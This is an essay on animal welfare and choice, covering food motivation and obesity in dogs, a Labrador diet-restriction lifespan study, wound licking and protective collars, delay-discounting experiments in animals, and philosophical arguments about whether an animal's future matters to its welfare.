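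Dog breeds that owners rated as most interested in food were also the most likely to be overweight, and differences in interest accounted for about half of the differences in risk between breeds. The correlation was 0.71 across breeds but only 0.19 across individual dogs. Averaging over a breed removes much of the large variation between households. Owners who strictly controlled food and exercise could keep even very keen eaters at a healthy weight.

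Obesity statistics are weak evidence about what dogs would choose to eat, because their owners feed them. But dogs have some influence over their owners. Owners of very food-motivated dogs were more likely to take steps such as weighing out portions, but they also gave their dogs more human food, which Morros-Nuevo and colleagues attribute to "pester power". An owner who means to respect a dog's wishes may teach it to beg more by rewarding its begging.

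When a dog has little interest in food, its owner may be the one who misjudges how much it needs. Among the dogs least interested in food, those whose owners intervened more were slightly fatter. The researchers suspect that some owners coax fussy dogs to eat because they think a normal dog should weigh more. If so, the dogs' appetites were a better guide to how much food they needed than their owners' idea of a healthy dog.

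How much an owner's control matters similarly depends on the dog's genetic risk of obesity. Wallis and her colleagues combined 16 genetic variants into a risk score for Labradors. Stricter control of diet and exercise was associated with lower body condition scores in dogs at high risk, but made no significant difference in those at low risk. Even within a breed, some dogs can apparently be given more freedom than others.

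### Forty-eight Labradors on two rations

Fat dogs tend to die younger, but surveys alone can't show that the fat is the cause, since an owner who overfeeds a dog may neglect it in other ways. An experiment that began in 1987 avoided this problem. Richard Kealy and colleagues reported its main results in *Effects of diet restriction on life span and age-related changes in dogs* (2002), and Lawler, Larson and colleagues reviewed the whole project in *Diet restriction and ageing in the dog* (2007).

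The researchers sorted 48 Labrador puppies from seven litters into pairs of littermates of the same sex and similar weight. They chose at random which puppy in each pair would get less food. From the age of eight weeks, one puppy ate as much as it liked, and the other received 75% of what its partner had eaten the day before. Both ate the same kind of food.

This arrangement lasted until the dogs were three and a quarter years old. The researchers then limited the free-feeding dogs too, because they were in danger of becoming seriously obese. They gave each one a fixed ration based on an ideal weight estimated from the size of its skeleton, and its partner continued to get 25% less. So for most of their lives, even the better-fed dogs couldn't eat as much as they wanted. They were still rather fat, but unlimited food would probably have done more harm than the experiment showed.

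| | Larger ration | 25% less |
|---|---|---|
| Average body condition score, ages 6 to 12 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Median lifespan | 11.2 years | 13.0 years |
| Median age at start of long-term treatment for any chronic condition | 9.9 years | 12.0 years |
| Arthritis of the hip on X-ray at age 2 | 42% | 4% |
| Arthritis of the hip on X-ray at age 5 | 52% | 13% |
| Arthritis of the hip on X-ray by the end of the study | 83% | 50% |
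| Arthritis in two or more types of joint at age 8 | 77% | 10% |

The dogs on the smaller ration lived nearly two years longer, and nine of the 24 were still alive when the last dog on the larger ration died. Both groups died of much the same diseases, but the leaner dogs got them later. At two years old, ten of the 24 dogs on the larger ration already had visible arthritis in their hips, compared with one of the dogs on the smaller ration.

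Because the researchers assigned littermates to the two groups at random, the difference in food is by far the most likely explanation. The exact numbers still call for caution. All the dogs were Labradors, a breed prone to obesity and arthritis. Arthritis on an X-ray doesn't always mean pain. Vets put down 46 of the 48 dogs, so lifespan depended partly on a judgement that a dog was too ill to go on. The vets followed rules that applied to the whole colony, but they could presumably see which dogs were fat. Several of the researchers worked for Nestlé, which makes pet food, though such a company has no obvious interest in finding that dogs should eat less.

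The result is clear if we judge welfare by health, but if we judge it by feelings, we also have to consider hunger. The leaner dogs were about as active as the others and no more aggressive, which is mildly reassuring. Their bodies also adapted, needing 17% less energy to maintain each kilogram of lean tissue. But the measurements that Lawler and colleagues describe cover blood, bones, joints and the immune system, not how hungry the dogs felt. Since the dogs on the smaller ration were at a normal weight, their hunger may have been no worse than that of any well-managed pet. Two extra years before chronic illness would probably outweigh that hunger, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

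The leaner dogs lived longer but still ate less over their lifetimes. A dog that lived 11.2 years on the larger ration ate 11.2 years' worth of it, while a dog that lived 13 years on three-quarters as much ate only about 9.8 years' worth (13 × 0.75). These figures are rough because rations changed during the dogs' lives. A dog that understood the results and cared only about the total amount it ate would still have picked the larger ration. The smaller ration was better for the dog only if other things counted too, such as moving without pain and having nearly two more years of walks and company.

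The dogs could not have learned any of this from their meals. The chicks could adjust their vitamin C intake because a poor choice soon made them feel worse, but an overfed Labrador doesn't feel worse soon after dinner. Experiments with delayed rewards test whether dogs can look ahead at all. Even excellent foresight would not have helped these dogs unless they had some way to find out that large meals lead to sore hips.

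### When to trust a food choice

We need an independent estimate of what an animal requires before we can call its choice unwise. This is hard because requirements vary with age, sex, breed and past diet. Male pigs, for example, choose more protein than females (228 versus 181 grams per kilogram in one comparison), so a nutritionist who set a single target for all pigs would wrongly conclude that one sex chose badly. Forbes and Kyriazakis recommend first feeding different animals a range of single diets to see which works best, then comparing that diet with what other animals choose for themselves.

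Some apparent mistakes also make sense over a longer period. When neither of two foods contains enough protein, pigs, sheep and chickens eat a good deal of the worse one, although they should presumably eat only the better one. One explanation is that an animal whose needs aren't met keeps sampling every food in case one improves. Sampling is a waste in a pen where the food never changes, but it could be valuable in a field where the plants change from week to week.

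The best evidence that a choice serves an animal's needs is that the choice changes when those needs change, as it did with the heated chicks and the growing pigs. We can test this with pets. If a dog eats less after a week of rich food, or more after a week of hard exercise, its appetite is responding to its needs. If it empties every bowl regardless, we learn almost nothing about how much food it needed. Lawler and colleagues state that most domestic dogs do not match their intake to their energy needs, so owners of most dogs will have to weigh the dog as well as the food.

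Experience with the particular foods also matters, as does how quickly they take effect. If a dog has lived on two diets and consistently prefers the one that doesn't upset its stomach, that preference deserves respect. Its enthusiasm for chocolate, however strong, is no evidence that chocolate is safe, because neither the dog nor its ancestors have had a chance to learn that it isn't. A preference for a third helping of a familiar, wholesome food falls between these cases, because the dog is probably right that the food is good for it but wrong about the amount.

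An animal's refusal to eat is often more informative than its eating. If a Labrador that eats whatever it is given walks away from a full bowl, something has probably changed, and loss of appetite is a common sign of illness. Its owner can reasonably call the vet the first evening it doesn't ask for more, even if they ignore that request on most evenings.

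## Wound licking, scratching and protective collars

A dog that pulls out its stitches may need a second operation the same day, whereas an overfed Labrador's sore hips come years after the meals that helped cause them. This makes it much easier to see that licking can do harm, but it is harder to find out how often it does. Vets routinely send dogs home in plastic collars, but the evidence for how much harm the collars prevent is weaker than the evidence that overfeeding does harm.

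### Why animals lick and scratch

Licking cleans a wound. Live Science's *Why do dogs and other animals lick their wounds?* quotes Benjamin Hart, an animal behaviour researcher, who traces the instinct to dogs' wolf ancestors and thinks its purpose is to wash off dirt. According to Vetstreet's *The Myth of the Clean Pet Mouth*, the tongue also removes dead tissue, but less well than a gauze sponge, which is available only to animals in human care.

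Licking probably soothes too, much as people rub an elbow they have just bumped. One theory is that prolonged licking releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers, so the dog feels better for a while. Scratching gives similar relief from an itch, and if a flea or tick is causing the itch, scratching may also remove it.

Saliva can kill some bacteria as well. In 1990, Hart and Powell tested dog saliva against several kinds in the laboratory. It killed *Escherichia coli* and *Streptococcus canis*, both of which can cause serious infections in newborn puppies, but had little effect on staphylococci. These results don't show that licking helps a wound to heal, though an experiment on mice comes closer. In *The effect of selective desalivation on wound healing in mice*, researchers removed two kinds of salivary gland from some mice, whose wounds then healed more slowly than those of mice given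 a sham operation. Mice with intact glands also healed more slowly when they lived alone, with no cage-mates to lick them, but the difference appeared only on day 2, not on days 4 and 6. Living alone made no difference to mice without the glands. If loneliness itself had slowed healing, it should have affected them too, so the missing saliva is the better explanation.

These benefits depend on the wound. A bite from another animal is open, dirty and full of bacteria, and a few minutes of licking may well improve it. A surgical incision starts out clean because the surgeon has clipped and disinfected the skin, and stitches hold its edges together while they heal. Licking removes little dirt from an incision, but the tongue can drag on the stitches and the teeth can cut them. Licking also brings in bacteria from the mouth, and saliva does little against staphylococci, a common cause of infection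 after surgery in dogs.

Licking stitches is therefore a fairly clear case of evolutionary mismatch. Cleaning bites by licking may have helped wolves survive, but their wounds had no stitches that licking could pull out. A pet recovering from surgery also has a lot of time to lick, because vets tell owners to keep it indoors and quiet, often for a week or more, and there are few other things it can do.

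### How often licking does harm

*Surgical castration in dogs* (Brunn, 2022) reviews a 2015 trial by Woodruff and colleagues in which 54 of 437 dogs, about 12%, injured themselves within 24 hours of castration. A later study of 400 puppies, whose wounds the surgeons closed with glue, recorded no self-injury in the same period. The puppies' age or the surgical technique may explain the difference, as may the quality of the observations, since Woodruff's team relied on shelter staff and owners to watch the dogs. Neither study recorded self-injury after the first day, and the counts don't show how many wounds reopened or became infected.

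In the worst cases, a dog's abdominal wound opens so far after surgery that its organs come out. VIN, an online network for vets, describes a survey by Rishniw and Kogan that collected more than 300 such cases from general and emergency vets. In about two-thirds of them, the dog ate some of its own organs. Most of the dogs had not worn a collar after the operation. The survey can't show how much a collar reduces the risk, because it covered only dogs whose wounds had failed. We would also need to know how many dogs healed normally without a collar. Some of the wounds may also have opened because the stitches gave way, before the dog touched them.

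Infection is more common. *Scalpel blade contamination and risk of postoperative surgical site infection* gives published rates of 3 to 10% after surgery on small animals. *Assessment of risk factors for surgical site infection*, a review of 11 papers, found rates from 2.3% to 25% for a common knee operation in which the surgeon cuts the dog's shin bone and fixes it at a new angle. These figures cover infections from all causes, and the risk is higher, for example, in heavier dogs and longer operations. Veterinary Practice News' *Exploring surgical site infections* advises owners to use a collar or similar device after even the simplest procedures, because licking can contribute to infection. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much licking contributes.

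It is hard to isolate the effect of preventing licking on infection rates. dvm360's *Improving Infection Rates After TPLO* describes a surgical team that began keeping dogs in collars at all times for 10 to 14 days after the knee operation, instead of only as needed. The team also introduced other precautions, such as single-use gloves for everyone who handled the dogs, so a change in the infection rate could not be credited to the collars alone. *Comparing the Incidence of Surgical-Site Infection* (Evers, Ringwood and DeGroot, 2024) compared two ways of preventing self-injury after the same operation. Such a comparison can show which method protects better, but not how many infections there would have been with no protection. To learn that, researchers would have to leave some dogs free to lick, which few vets or owners would agree to.

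Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. *Retrospective evaluation of postoperative joint immobilization using a temporary calcaneotibial screw* describes three dogs that developed injuries from their bandages after surgery on a hind leg. Two of them had not worn collars at home and had chewed and licked the bandage. But one of those two also had a splint that nobody had checked for more than five weeks, and that alone could have caused the injury.

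We can be confident that licking and chewing sometimes open wounds. Animal Medical Center (2023), an animal hospital, shows three dogs whose incisions reopened because they weren't wearing collars. Any estimate of how often this happens is much less certain.

### When licking keeps the sore going

A dog can injure itself by licking even if it has no stitches. In acral lick dermatitis, a dog licks one spot, usually on a lower leg, until the skin becomes raw and then thick and hard. Bacteria get into the damaged skin, the infection itches or hurts, and the dog licks more. The sore may therefore last long after whatever started the licking has healed.

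*Synopsis of the antimicrobial use guidelines for canine pyoderma*, guidance from an international society for companion animal infections, classes lick dermatitis as a deep skin infection. Such infections can be painful and may spread to the blood. The guidance recommends treating every case with antibacterial drugs that act throughout the body, and using laboratory tests to choose the drug.

Lick dermatitis also shows that counting an animal's satisfied preferences can be a misleading way to judge its welfare. Every bout of licking gives the dog something it wants, and a dog with a bad sore may have dozens of bouts a day. By that count, it is better off than a dog with healthy skin and no wish to lick. But much of the relief is from an itch that earlier licking helped to cause. If the sore healed, the itch would go too, and the dog would have no reason to miss the relief.

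### What a collar costs the animal

Preventing licking also has drawbacks. The usual device is the Elizabethan collar, a cone round the neck that keeps the mouth away from the body and the paws away from the face. Shenoda, Ward and colleagues (2020), in *The Cone of Shame*, surveyed 434 owners whose dog or cat had worn one in the previous year. More than half of the animals wore it to protect a surgical wound on the body, and about a fifth wore it because of a skin condition.

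The owners rated their pet's quality of life before and while it wore the collar. They rated it worse with the collar in 77.4% of cases, better in 12.9%, and the same in the rest. About 60% said that their pet had difficulty drinking, and two-thirds that the collar interfered with play. About a quarter reported an injury from the collar. Most injuries were minor, and itching or irritation was the most common, but some animals walked into walls or fell downstairs. One owner wrote that the animal's "distress with this collar was worse than his constant licking". A collar also stops useful grooming, so a cat that wears one for a long time may have more fleas.

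These percentages probably overstate the problem. Owners chose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about collars had more reason to. More than a third worked with animals, so they may have noticed more than most owners would. The survey didn't record whether the animal was a dog or a cat, or what type of collar it wore. Most of the animals were ill or recovering from surgery, which could have lowered their quality of life with or without a collar. However, several owners saw their pet's mood drop as soon as the collar went on and recover as soon as it came off, which illness can't easily explain.

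Shenoda and her colleagues also found that difficulty with drinking, difficulty with play, and irritation best predicted a worse rating. The estimates are very imprecise. Pets that couldn't drink at all in the collar had about 5 times the odds of a worse rating compared with pets whose drinking it didn't affect, but pets whose drinking it affected only minimally had nearly 10 times the odds. A small difficulty is unlikely to be worse than a total one. With so few animals in each group, the survey can suggest which problems to look out for but not how much each one matters.

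A more basic limitation is that the survey compares life in a collar with life before it, whereas an owner deciding whether to use a collar needs to compare it with life without one while the wound heals. Animal Medical Center criticises the survey on similar grounds, arguing that a second operation to close an incision would reduce the animal's quality of life even more. That is probably true of any animal that needs a second operation. But most of the animals that avoid one might have avoided it without a collar, and wearing the collar lowers their quality of life too.

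The collars don't always work, either. Nearly a quarter of the animals in the survey sometimes got the collar off by themselves, and about 5% did so often. One dog learned to flatten its collar against a wall to reach its stitches. After eye surgery, a Pekingese rubbed the eye on the floor past the edge of its collar and needed a second operation.

### Softer alternatives

If a gentler alternative protects the wound equally well, the animal can heal without most of these problems. Just over half of the owners in the survey had tried an alternative. Inflatable collars and T-shirts or wraps were the most popular.

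Two trials have compared collars with clothing, both in cats that had just been spayed. Isil and Yanmaz (2025), in *Effects of Elizabethan Collar and Wound Protection Corset on Pain and Discomfort*, randomly gave 13 cats a collar and 13 a stretchy body corset, then watched them for 96 hours. Three of the cats in collars tried to paw them off and seven shook their heads, while none of the cats in corsets did either. The two groups didn't differ significantly in pain scores or salivary cortisol, a stress hormone.

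The cats noticed the collars more than the corsets. But measuring head-shaking favours the corset, because a garment round the body gives a cat little reason to shake its head. We can't conclude much either way from the cortisol result, since the researchers doubt that their test measured the hormone accurately in cats. The trial was designed to compare pain and discomfort, so it doesn't show that a corset protects stitches as well as a collar.

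*Effect of post-operative clothing, bandage, and collar application on stress after ovariohysterectomy* (Esin, Raouf and colleagues, 2025) divided 60 cats into groups wearing collars, bandages or clothing. It concluded that collars caused the most stress and clothing the least, based on a pain scale and blood serotonin. Blood serotonin is a doubtful guide to how a cat feels, because serotonin affects mood by acting in the brain, while most of the body's supply is in the gut and blood. The pain scores are more relevant. Isil and Yanmaz used a version of the same scale and found no difference, perhaps because their trial was smaller.

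Both trials modestly favour clothing for cats, but the same may not hold for a large dog that chews through fabric. Dog owners in Shenoda's survey had mixed experiences. One dog that panicked in a cone was fine in a T-shirt tied to its harness, but another could still reach a wound on its leg when it wore an inflatable collar. The position of the wound also matters, since a suit can cover a belly but not a paw. *How To Put A Cone Collar On Your Dog*, from the British veterinary charity PDSA, says that whatever the owner chooses must completely stop the dog from reaching the wound while still letting it eat, drink, sleep and go to the toilet.

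Training can also make a collar easier to bear. Before surgery, some owners in the survey trained their dogs to wear one, and some thought this helped. However, one very anxious dog panicked despite the training.

### Ten days in a collar against the risk of infection

A hedonist would decide by comparing the discomfort of the collar with the suffering it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the collar costs the dog *c* units of discomfort a day for ten days, including the lost relief of licking. Let *p* be the chance that the dog will get an infection if it is free to lick but not if it wears the collar. If an infection costs *s* units a day for *t* days, the collar is worth wearing when

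*p* × *s* × *t* > 10 × *c*

In a hypothetical case, wearing a collar reduces a dog's welfare by 2 units a day for 10 days, or 20 units in total, while an infection reduces it by 5 units a day for 20 days, or 100 units in total. If free licking has a 30% chance of causing an infection, the expected loss without the collar is 30 units, so the dog should wear it. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 5 units, and the collar does more harm than good. The two losses are equal when the chance is 20%.

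If a body suit lowers the dog's welfare by half a unit a day, or 5 units in all, but prevents only three-quarters of the infections that licking would cause, the total expected welfare loss is 5 units plus a quarter of the expected loss from leaving the dog unprotected.

| Chance that free licking causes an infection (illustrative) | Expected cost with no protection | Expected cost with a suit | Expected cost with a collar | Best option |
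|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 5.5 | 20 | No protection |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 20 | Suit |
| 30% | 30 | 12.5 | 20 | Suit |
| 70% | 70 | 22.5 | 20 | Collar |

The suit is better than nothing once the chance of infection is above about 7%, and the collar is better than the suit only above 60%. So a milder device can be the best choice over a wide range of risks even if it protects less well. It can also make sense for a dog whose risk is too low to justify a collar.

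The severity and length of an infection matter as much as its probability. MVMA's *Reducing Surgical Site Infections* (2020), a Canadian guide for vets, cites a study of dogs that had the knee operation. Vets closed the cases of infected dogs after an average of 194 days, compared with 71 for the others, and the infected dogs needed about four extra visits. A dog won't be in pain on all of those 123 extra days, but if they average even 2 units of harm each, an infection does 246 units of harm, and the collar becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 8% instead of 20%.

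Dogs also differ in how much a collar distresses them. Some get used to one within a day, while others refuse to drink. A dog that suffers 6 units a day would suffer 60 units over the ten days, so in the original example the collar would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 60%. That dog's owner has a strong reason to try a suit first.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate. Published infection rates can't be used for it, because they include infections unrelated to licking, and some of the dogs presumably wore collars. Woodruff's 12% is the share of dogs that injured themselves, not the share that got infections. Even the average would only be a starting point, since a dog that goes for its stitches whenever it can is at much greater risk than one that ignores them. This is a reason to watch the dog before deciding how much protection it needs.

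Vets can reasonably reply that owners can't watch a dog all night and that a dog may need only a few minutes to pull out its stitches. An owner can take off an unnecessary collar in the morning but can't undo the harm of a reopened abdomen. A very small chance of death, which the example leaves out, could outweigh ten days of discomfort. These are good reasons to use a collar by default for the first nights after major surgery, but weaker reasons to keep every dog in one for ten days after a minor operation.

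### What licking can reveal

A dog that needs to stop licking may still have a good reason to lick. Licking can be a sign of pain, itching or stress, and a collar treats none of them. *Laparoscopic ovariectomy provides favourable peri‐ and postoperative outcomes compared with ovariohysterectomy*, a study of spayed dogs, recorded unusual licking or chewing of other parts of the body, along with loss of appetite and irritability, as possible signs of trouble after surgery. An owner who notices such licking should ask the vet whether the dog needs better pain relief, a collar or both.

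Lick dermatitis has more possible causes. A dog may lick its leg because of an allergy, a sore joint or nerve pain, or because it is bored or distressed when left alone. *Antimicrobial use guidelines for canine pyoderma*, the full version of the guidance on skin infections, advises vets to investigate underlying causes of deep infections where they have reason to suspect them. Any of these causes can produce the same licking, so a vet can use it to decide where to start looking but not what to prescribe.

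One very anxious dog in Shenoda's survey had injured itself by licking obsessively, and its only treatment was a collar. The collar gave some of its wounds time to heal but made its anxiety worse, and the dog took several days after the collar came off to return to its usual, still anxious, state. Licking may have been a bad way for the dog to calm itself, but the collar prevented it without giving the dog another way. Shenoda and colleagues suggest that painkillers and drugs for itching or anxiety could reduce the need for collars, and call for research to test this.

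More pain relief doesn't always mean less wound damage. *Is there a reasonable excuse for not providing post-operative analgesia* reports an experiment on rats recovering from nerve surgery, in which some wounds reopened under every pain treatment. On the first day, wounds reopened in 7 of the 17 rats given the strongest combination of drugs, compared with 3 of 12 in each of several other groups. The researchers think the local anaesthetic in the combination probably contributed. Perhaps the numb skin felt strange, or the rats could bite it without the usual pain. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that every animal that damages its wound is in pain.

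A collar can also make it hard for the owner to tell whether the dog has lost interest in its leg or just can't reach it. More than half of the owners in the survey took the collar off only while they were supervising, which gives the dog a rest and lets the owner see what it does. If the dog settles down to sleep, the itch or pain has probably eased. If it goes straight back to the same spot after the skin has healed, it needs to be examined again more than it needs another week in the collar.

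## Whether animals can weigh their own future, and whether it matters

If a dog goes straight back to licking its leg when the collar comes off, its owner may conclude that it doesn't think about the future. Ian Duncan made a similar claim about animals in general in 1978. Fraser and Matthews quote his reason, which was that a growing number of experiments showed animals preferring an immediate reward to an equal or larger one later.

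A hen that keeps returning to a trap-nest may not connect the nest with the hours she then spends shut inside. She may remember the wait but give it little weight while the urge to lay is strong. Or she may take the wait fully into account and still find the nest worth it. Only the last case would make her choice good evidence that using the nest was better for her overall.

An experimenter could test these explanations by offering hens two similar nests, one that opened as soon as the hen had laid and one that held her for hours. A hen that learned to use only the first would have linked the second to the long confinement. The experimenter could then put the first nest behind a heavy door to see how hard she would push to avoid the wait. A hen that kept using both might still hate the confinement but be unable to link it to the nest she chose, because the unpleasant part may begin too long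 after she enters.

### How a delay can reverse a choice

The simplest formula for discounting, or giving a reward or harm less weight the later it comes, is exponential:

*V* = *A* × *d*ᵗ

Here *A* is the reward's value if it came at once, *t* is the delay, *V* is the reward's value to the animal now, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9 per minute, a reward worth 10 is worth 9 when it is a minute away and 8.1 when it is two minutes away. Every extra minute removes the same proportion of the value, so an animal that discounts in this way and prefers the larger of two rewards will go on preferring it as both draw nearer.

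The other common formula is hyperbolic:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kt*)

The larger *k* is, the more steeply the animal discounts. Under this formula, the first minute of delay removes a large share of the reward's value and each later minute removes less, so a preference can reverse. Suppose an animal can have a reward worth 4 or wait five minutes longer for one worth 10, and *k* is 1 per minute.

| Minutes until the smaller reward | Present value of the smaller reward | Present value of the larger reward | Preferred |
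|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.63 | Larger |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.11 | Larger |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.43 | Smaller |
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.67 | Smaller |

The animal changes its mind when the smaller reward is about two minutes and twenty seconds away, although neither reward has changed and it has learned nothing new.

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green found in 1972 that pigeons' preferences can reverse depending on how far ahead they choose. At the last moment, the birds took a little food at once rather than twice as much four seconds later. But the further in advance they chose, the more often they picked an option that would leave only the larger, later amount available, in effect removing the temptation. This makes it hard to judge what a pigeon values by its choices alone, because the same bird has expressed opposite preferences about the same food. We could trust the earlier choice because it gets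 the bird more to eat, but that reason comes from outside the pigeon's choices.

Sumpter, Foster and Temple (2002), in *Assessing Animals' Preferences*, apply the idea to overeating. They warn that an animal may choose an immediate consequence that is bad for it in the long run, such as eating so much that it becomes obese. Discounting could explain this only if the later harm affected the animal's choice. A dog that has never connected its dinners with its sore hips doesn't consider the soreness when it eats, so we can't work out from a dog's overeating how steeply it discounts.

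### Hens that would wait for a jackpot

To measure discounting, an experimenter has to make sure the animal knows what follows from each choice. Abeyesinghe, Nicol and colleagues (2005), in *Can domestic fowl, Gallus gallus domesticus, show self-control?*, trained 16 hens to peck two lit keys, one red and one green. One key gave three seconds at a food trough after a two-second delay, and the other gave seven seconds after a six-second delay. Sometimes only one key was lit, so that every hen kept experiencing both outcomes. A new trial began every minute whichever key the hen had pecked, so she couldn't make up for a small reward by starting the next trial sooner.

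Choosing the longer wait would have given the hens more than twice as much food, but they did so only 29% of the time, and less often in later sessions than in earlier ones. In a maze where the same hens walked into one of two compartments to get the food, they chose the longer wait 45% of the time. This was no different from chance, and the hens may not have learned which compartment was which.

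Perhaps the hens could not combine how long they would wait with how much food they would get. To find out, the researchers gave two groups of new hens a bigger incentive. Each hen could choose three seconds of food after a two-second delay or 22 seconds of food after a longer delay. The longer delay was 22 seconds for one group and only six seconds for the other. The researchers called the six-second option the jackpot.

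| Larger, later option | How often hens chose it |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds of food after 6 seconds (first experiment) | 29% |
| 22 seconds of food after 22 seconds | 22% |
| 22 seconds of food after 6 seconds (jackpot) | 93% |

The hens offered the jackpot waited six seconds, a delay that the hens in the first experiment had mostly refused. They could evidently take both the delay and the amount of food into account. The researchers conclude that hens are not entirely "stuck in time", as one psychologist had suggested animals might be, and that the hens in the first experiment were impulsive because a delay made food worth less to them.

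We can estimate how much less from a separate test, in which hens ate about 0.37 grams of food in three seconds, 0.85 grams in seven seconds and 2.69 grams in 22 seconds. If the value of a reward is proportional to the food eaten, the exponential formula fits all three results only if *d* is between about 0.61 and 0.81 per second. Food would then lose between a fifth and two-fifths of its value with every second of delay. At that rate, a meal a minute away would be worth at most a few millionths of the same meal now, so a hen would have no reason to cross a yard for grain.

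Hens cross yards for grain, so this figure can't describe how they value the future in general. Abeyesinghe and colleagues mention work on blue jays that makes a similar point. Formulas fitted to such experiments typically imply that a reward loses 10 to 50% of its value in the first second, which seems excessive. The birds may instead be following a simple rule, such as choosing whatever food comes soonest. In the wild, where finishing one meal lets a bird start looking for the next, this rule may bring in about as much food as careful planning would. It fails in the experiments because taking the quick reward doesn't make the next trial start any sooner.

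Some discounting is also sensible. A predator or rival may take the food before the animal gets it, or the food may rot, so a delayed reward is worth less than one the animal can eat now. The researchers suggest that looking further ahead may not be useful to a hen. This complicates Duncan's claim, because an animal that prefers the immediate reward may understand the later one but have inherited a tendency to distrust it.

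### Longer waits

Other species have waited longer. In a 2007 study by Alexandra Rosati and colleagues, chimpanzees and bonobos chose between two pieces of food at once and six pieces after a delay. On average, bonobos would wait a little over a minute and chimpanzees about two minutes. When people faced a similar choice with snacks and a two-minute delay, they waited less often than the chimpanzees. Since people can think about their future, impatience in such a test is weak evidence that an animal can't.

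In 2021, Schnell and colleagues showed six cuttlefish a piece of raw prawn, which they could eat immediately, and a live shrimp, which they preferred but could reach only when a door opened. A cuttlefish that took the prawn lost the shrimp. Their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, depending on the individual. When the door to the shrimp was never going to open, they generally took the prawn, so staring at the shrimp had not just made them forget the prawn. In later work with Eurasian jays, some of the same researchers found that the most patient bird could wait five and a half minutes for a mealworm, while the least patient could wait only about 20 seconds.

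These waits are impressive for animals, but choosing a diet wisely would be much harder. The jay can see its mealworm the whole time. The hens had many sessions to learn what each key did, and needed 10 to 42 more before their choices settled. An overfed Labrador may have arthritis in its hips at two years old, after a delay more than two million times as long as the 22 seconds that most hens refused to wait.

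The experiments also offered the animals a better reward for waiting. A dog that left its stitches alone would only avoid an infection, and it would have no way to notice that it had. A trainer can add a reward by giving the dog food for leaving the wound alone. The dog may then behave as if it cared about the wound, but it will be doing so for the food.

### Do jays and apes plan?

An animal can wait for food it can see without imagining the future, so researchers have looked for better evidence in animals that prepare for something that isn't there yet. But some preparation doesn't require thinking about the future either. A young squirrel stores nuts before it has ever seen a winter. Experiments therefore need to put animals in situations that natural selection could not have prepared them for in detail.

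Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it, plan for the future. For six days, eight jays woke alternately in a room where they got breakfast and a room where they didn't. Then one evening, without warning, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts that they could hide in either room. The birds hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room always provided peanuts for breakfast and the other dog food, and the jays tended to hide each food in the room that didn't provide it.

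Raby and colleagues interpreted their 2007 results as evidence that the jays were planning for the next morning. But a jay might also learn to hide food wherever it has been hungry, or wherever a certain food has been scarce, without planning for the next morning. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays in two experiments where planning and this simpler habit would lead the birds to hide food in different places. The birds spread their food fairly evenly, which fits neither explanation and leaves the original finding hard to interpret.

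The best-known evidence from apes is a 2006 study in which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of a device. They then blocked the device and let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools before it had to leave the room. When the apes returned an hour later, they could use the device if they had kept a suitable tool. The apes took suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance, and some did so after a night away.

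Sceptics such as Thomas Suddendorf reply that the tool had already led to grapes, so an ape might hold on to it because it had become attractive in itself. Mulcahy and Call anticipated this with a further test, in which apes could get the grapes by bringing back a tool but had no device to use it on. The apes did worse, which suggests that they didn't keep tools merely because they were rewarded for it. But in 2018 Johan Lind showed that a computer model that learned only by association could reproduce similar results from ravens. The dispute continues because both sides predict much the same behaviour in most experiments.

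It may not matter much here who is right. If jays and apes do plan, they have planned for food a few hours away, and they knew what to expect from what they had learned shortly beforehand. That would refute the view that all animals live entirely in the present. But it would give us little reason to believe that a dog can compare the pleasure of eating with arthritis several years later, so a modest version of Duncan's claim survives.

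### Can a cow have a good year?

The philosopher David Velleman denies that an animal's future matters to its welfare if the animal has no idea of that future. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he argues that a cow can fare well or badly at a particular moment, but that no period of its life longer than a moment can be good or bad for it.

He begins with two human lives that contain the same total of good and bad moments. One starts in misery and rises to contentment, and the other starts in contentment and sinks into misery. Most people would say that the first is the better life. If they are right, or even if their opinion makes sense, then how well a life goes depends partly on how its moments fit together, for example on whether an early struggle paid off, and not only on their total.

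People can care about how their lives fit together, but Velleman assumes that a cow can't even think of itself as lasting from one moment to the next. He also holds that something can be good in itself for an individual only if that individual is capable of caring about it. A cow can care about the grass it is eating but not about having a good morning followed by a bad afternoon, so on his principle that sequence has no value in itself for the cow.

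Velleman concludes that a cow's good and bad moments are "simply unavailable for addition", even if we do the adding for it. Any total depends on a judgement about how moments combine. We might judge that two good moments are twice as good as one, or that the second adds less than the first. He thinks nothing in the cow's outlook favours either judgement, so any total would be our own invention.

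He also rejects an appeal to what a better-informed cow would want. Such a cow could compare whole sequences, but it would realise that its ordinary self can't want them, so it wouldn't bother wanting its ordinary self to want them.

If Velleman is right, the hedonist's formula of multiplying the intensity of pleasure or pain by its duration has no meaning for a cow, and presumably none for a dog. We could say that licking a wound is pleasant for the dog now and that an open wound will be painful next week, but not that leaving the wound alone would be better for the dog overall.

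Velleman's argument doesn't help someone who wants to let the dog lick. He insists, in discussing people, that no moment takes priority over any other, and if the same holds for dogs, the present moment has no priority over a later one. His argument also undermines the case for licking, because if a dog's good moments can't accumulate, ten minutes of relief is no better for it than one minute.

### Bradley's two futures

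Bradley makes the most direct objection in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*. Suppose a cow could either be tortured constantly until it dies or live happy and free. Velleman can say that the second future contains better moments, but he has to say that neither future is better for the cow. Bradley thinks this can't be right, and it is hard to disagree. Even if no method of combining the value of a cow's moments is uniquely correct, one that ranks the torture as highly as the happiness is surely worse than one that doesn't.

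Bradley also explains why Velleman's principle is tempting. Some things get all their value from the value of their parts. A school class can be happy because each child is, and this is good even though the class itself can't care about anything. Other things are valuable because of how their parts fit together, such as a life in which someone overcomes early misfortune. Perhaps only an individual that can think about its life as a whole can have a life with this second kind of value. But a year could still be good for a cow because the moments in it are good, just as the class is happy because its children are.

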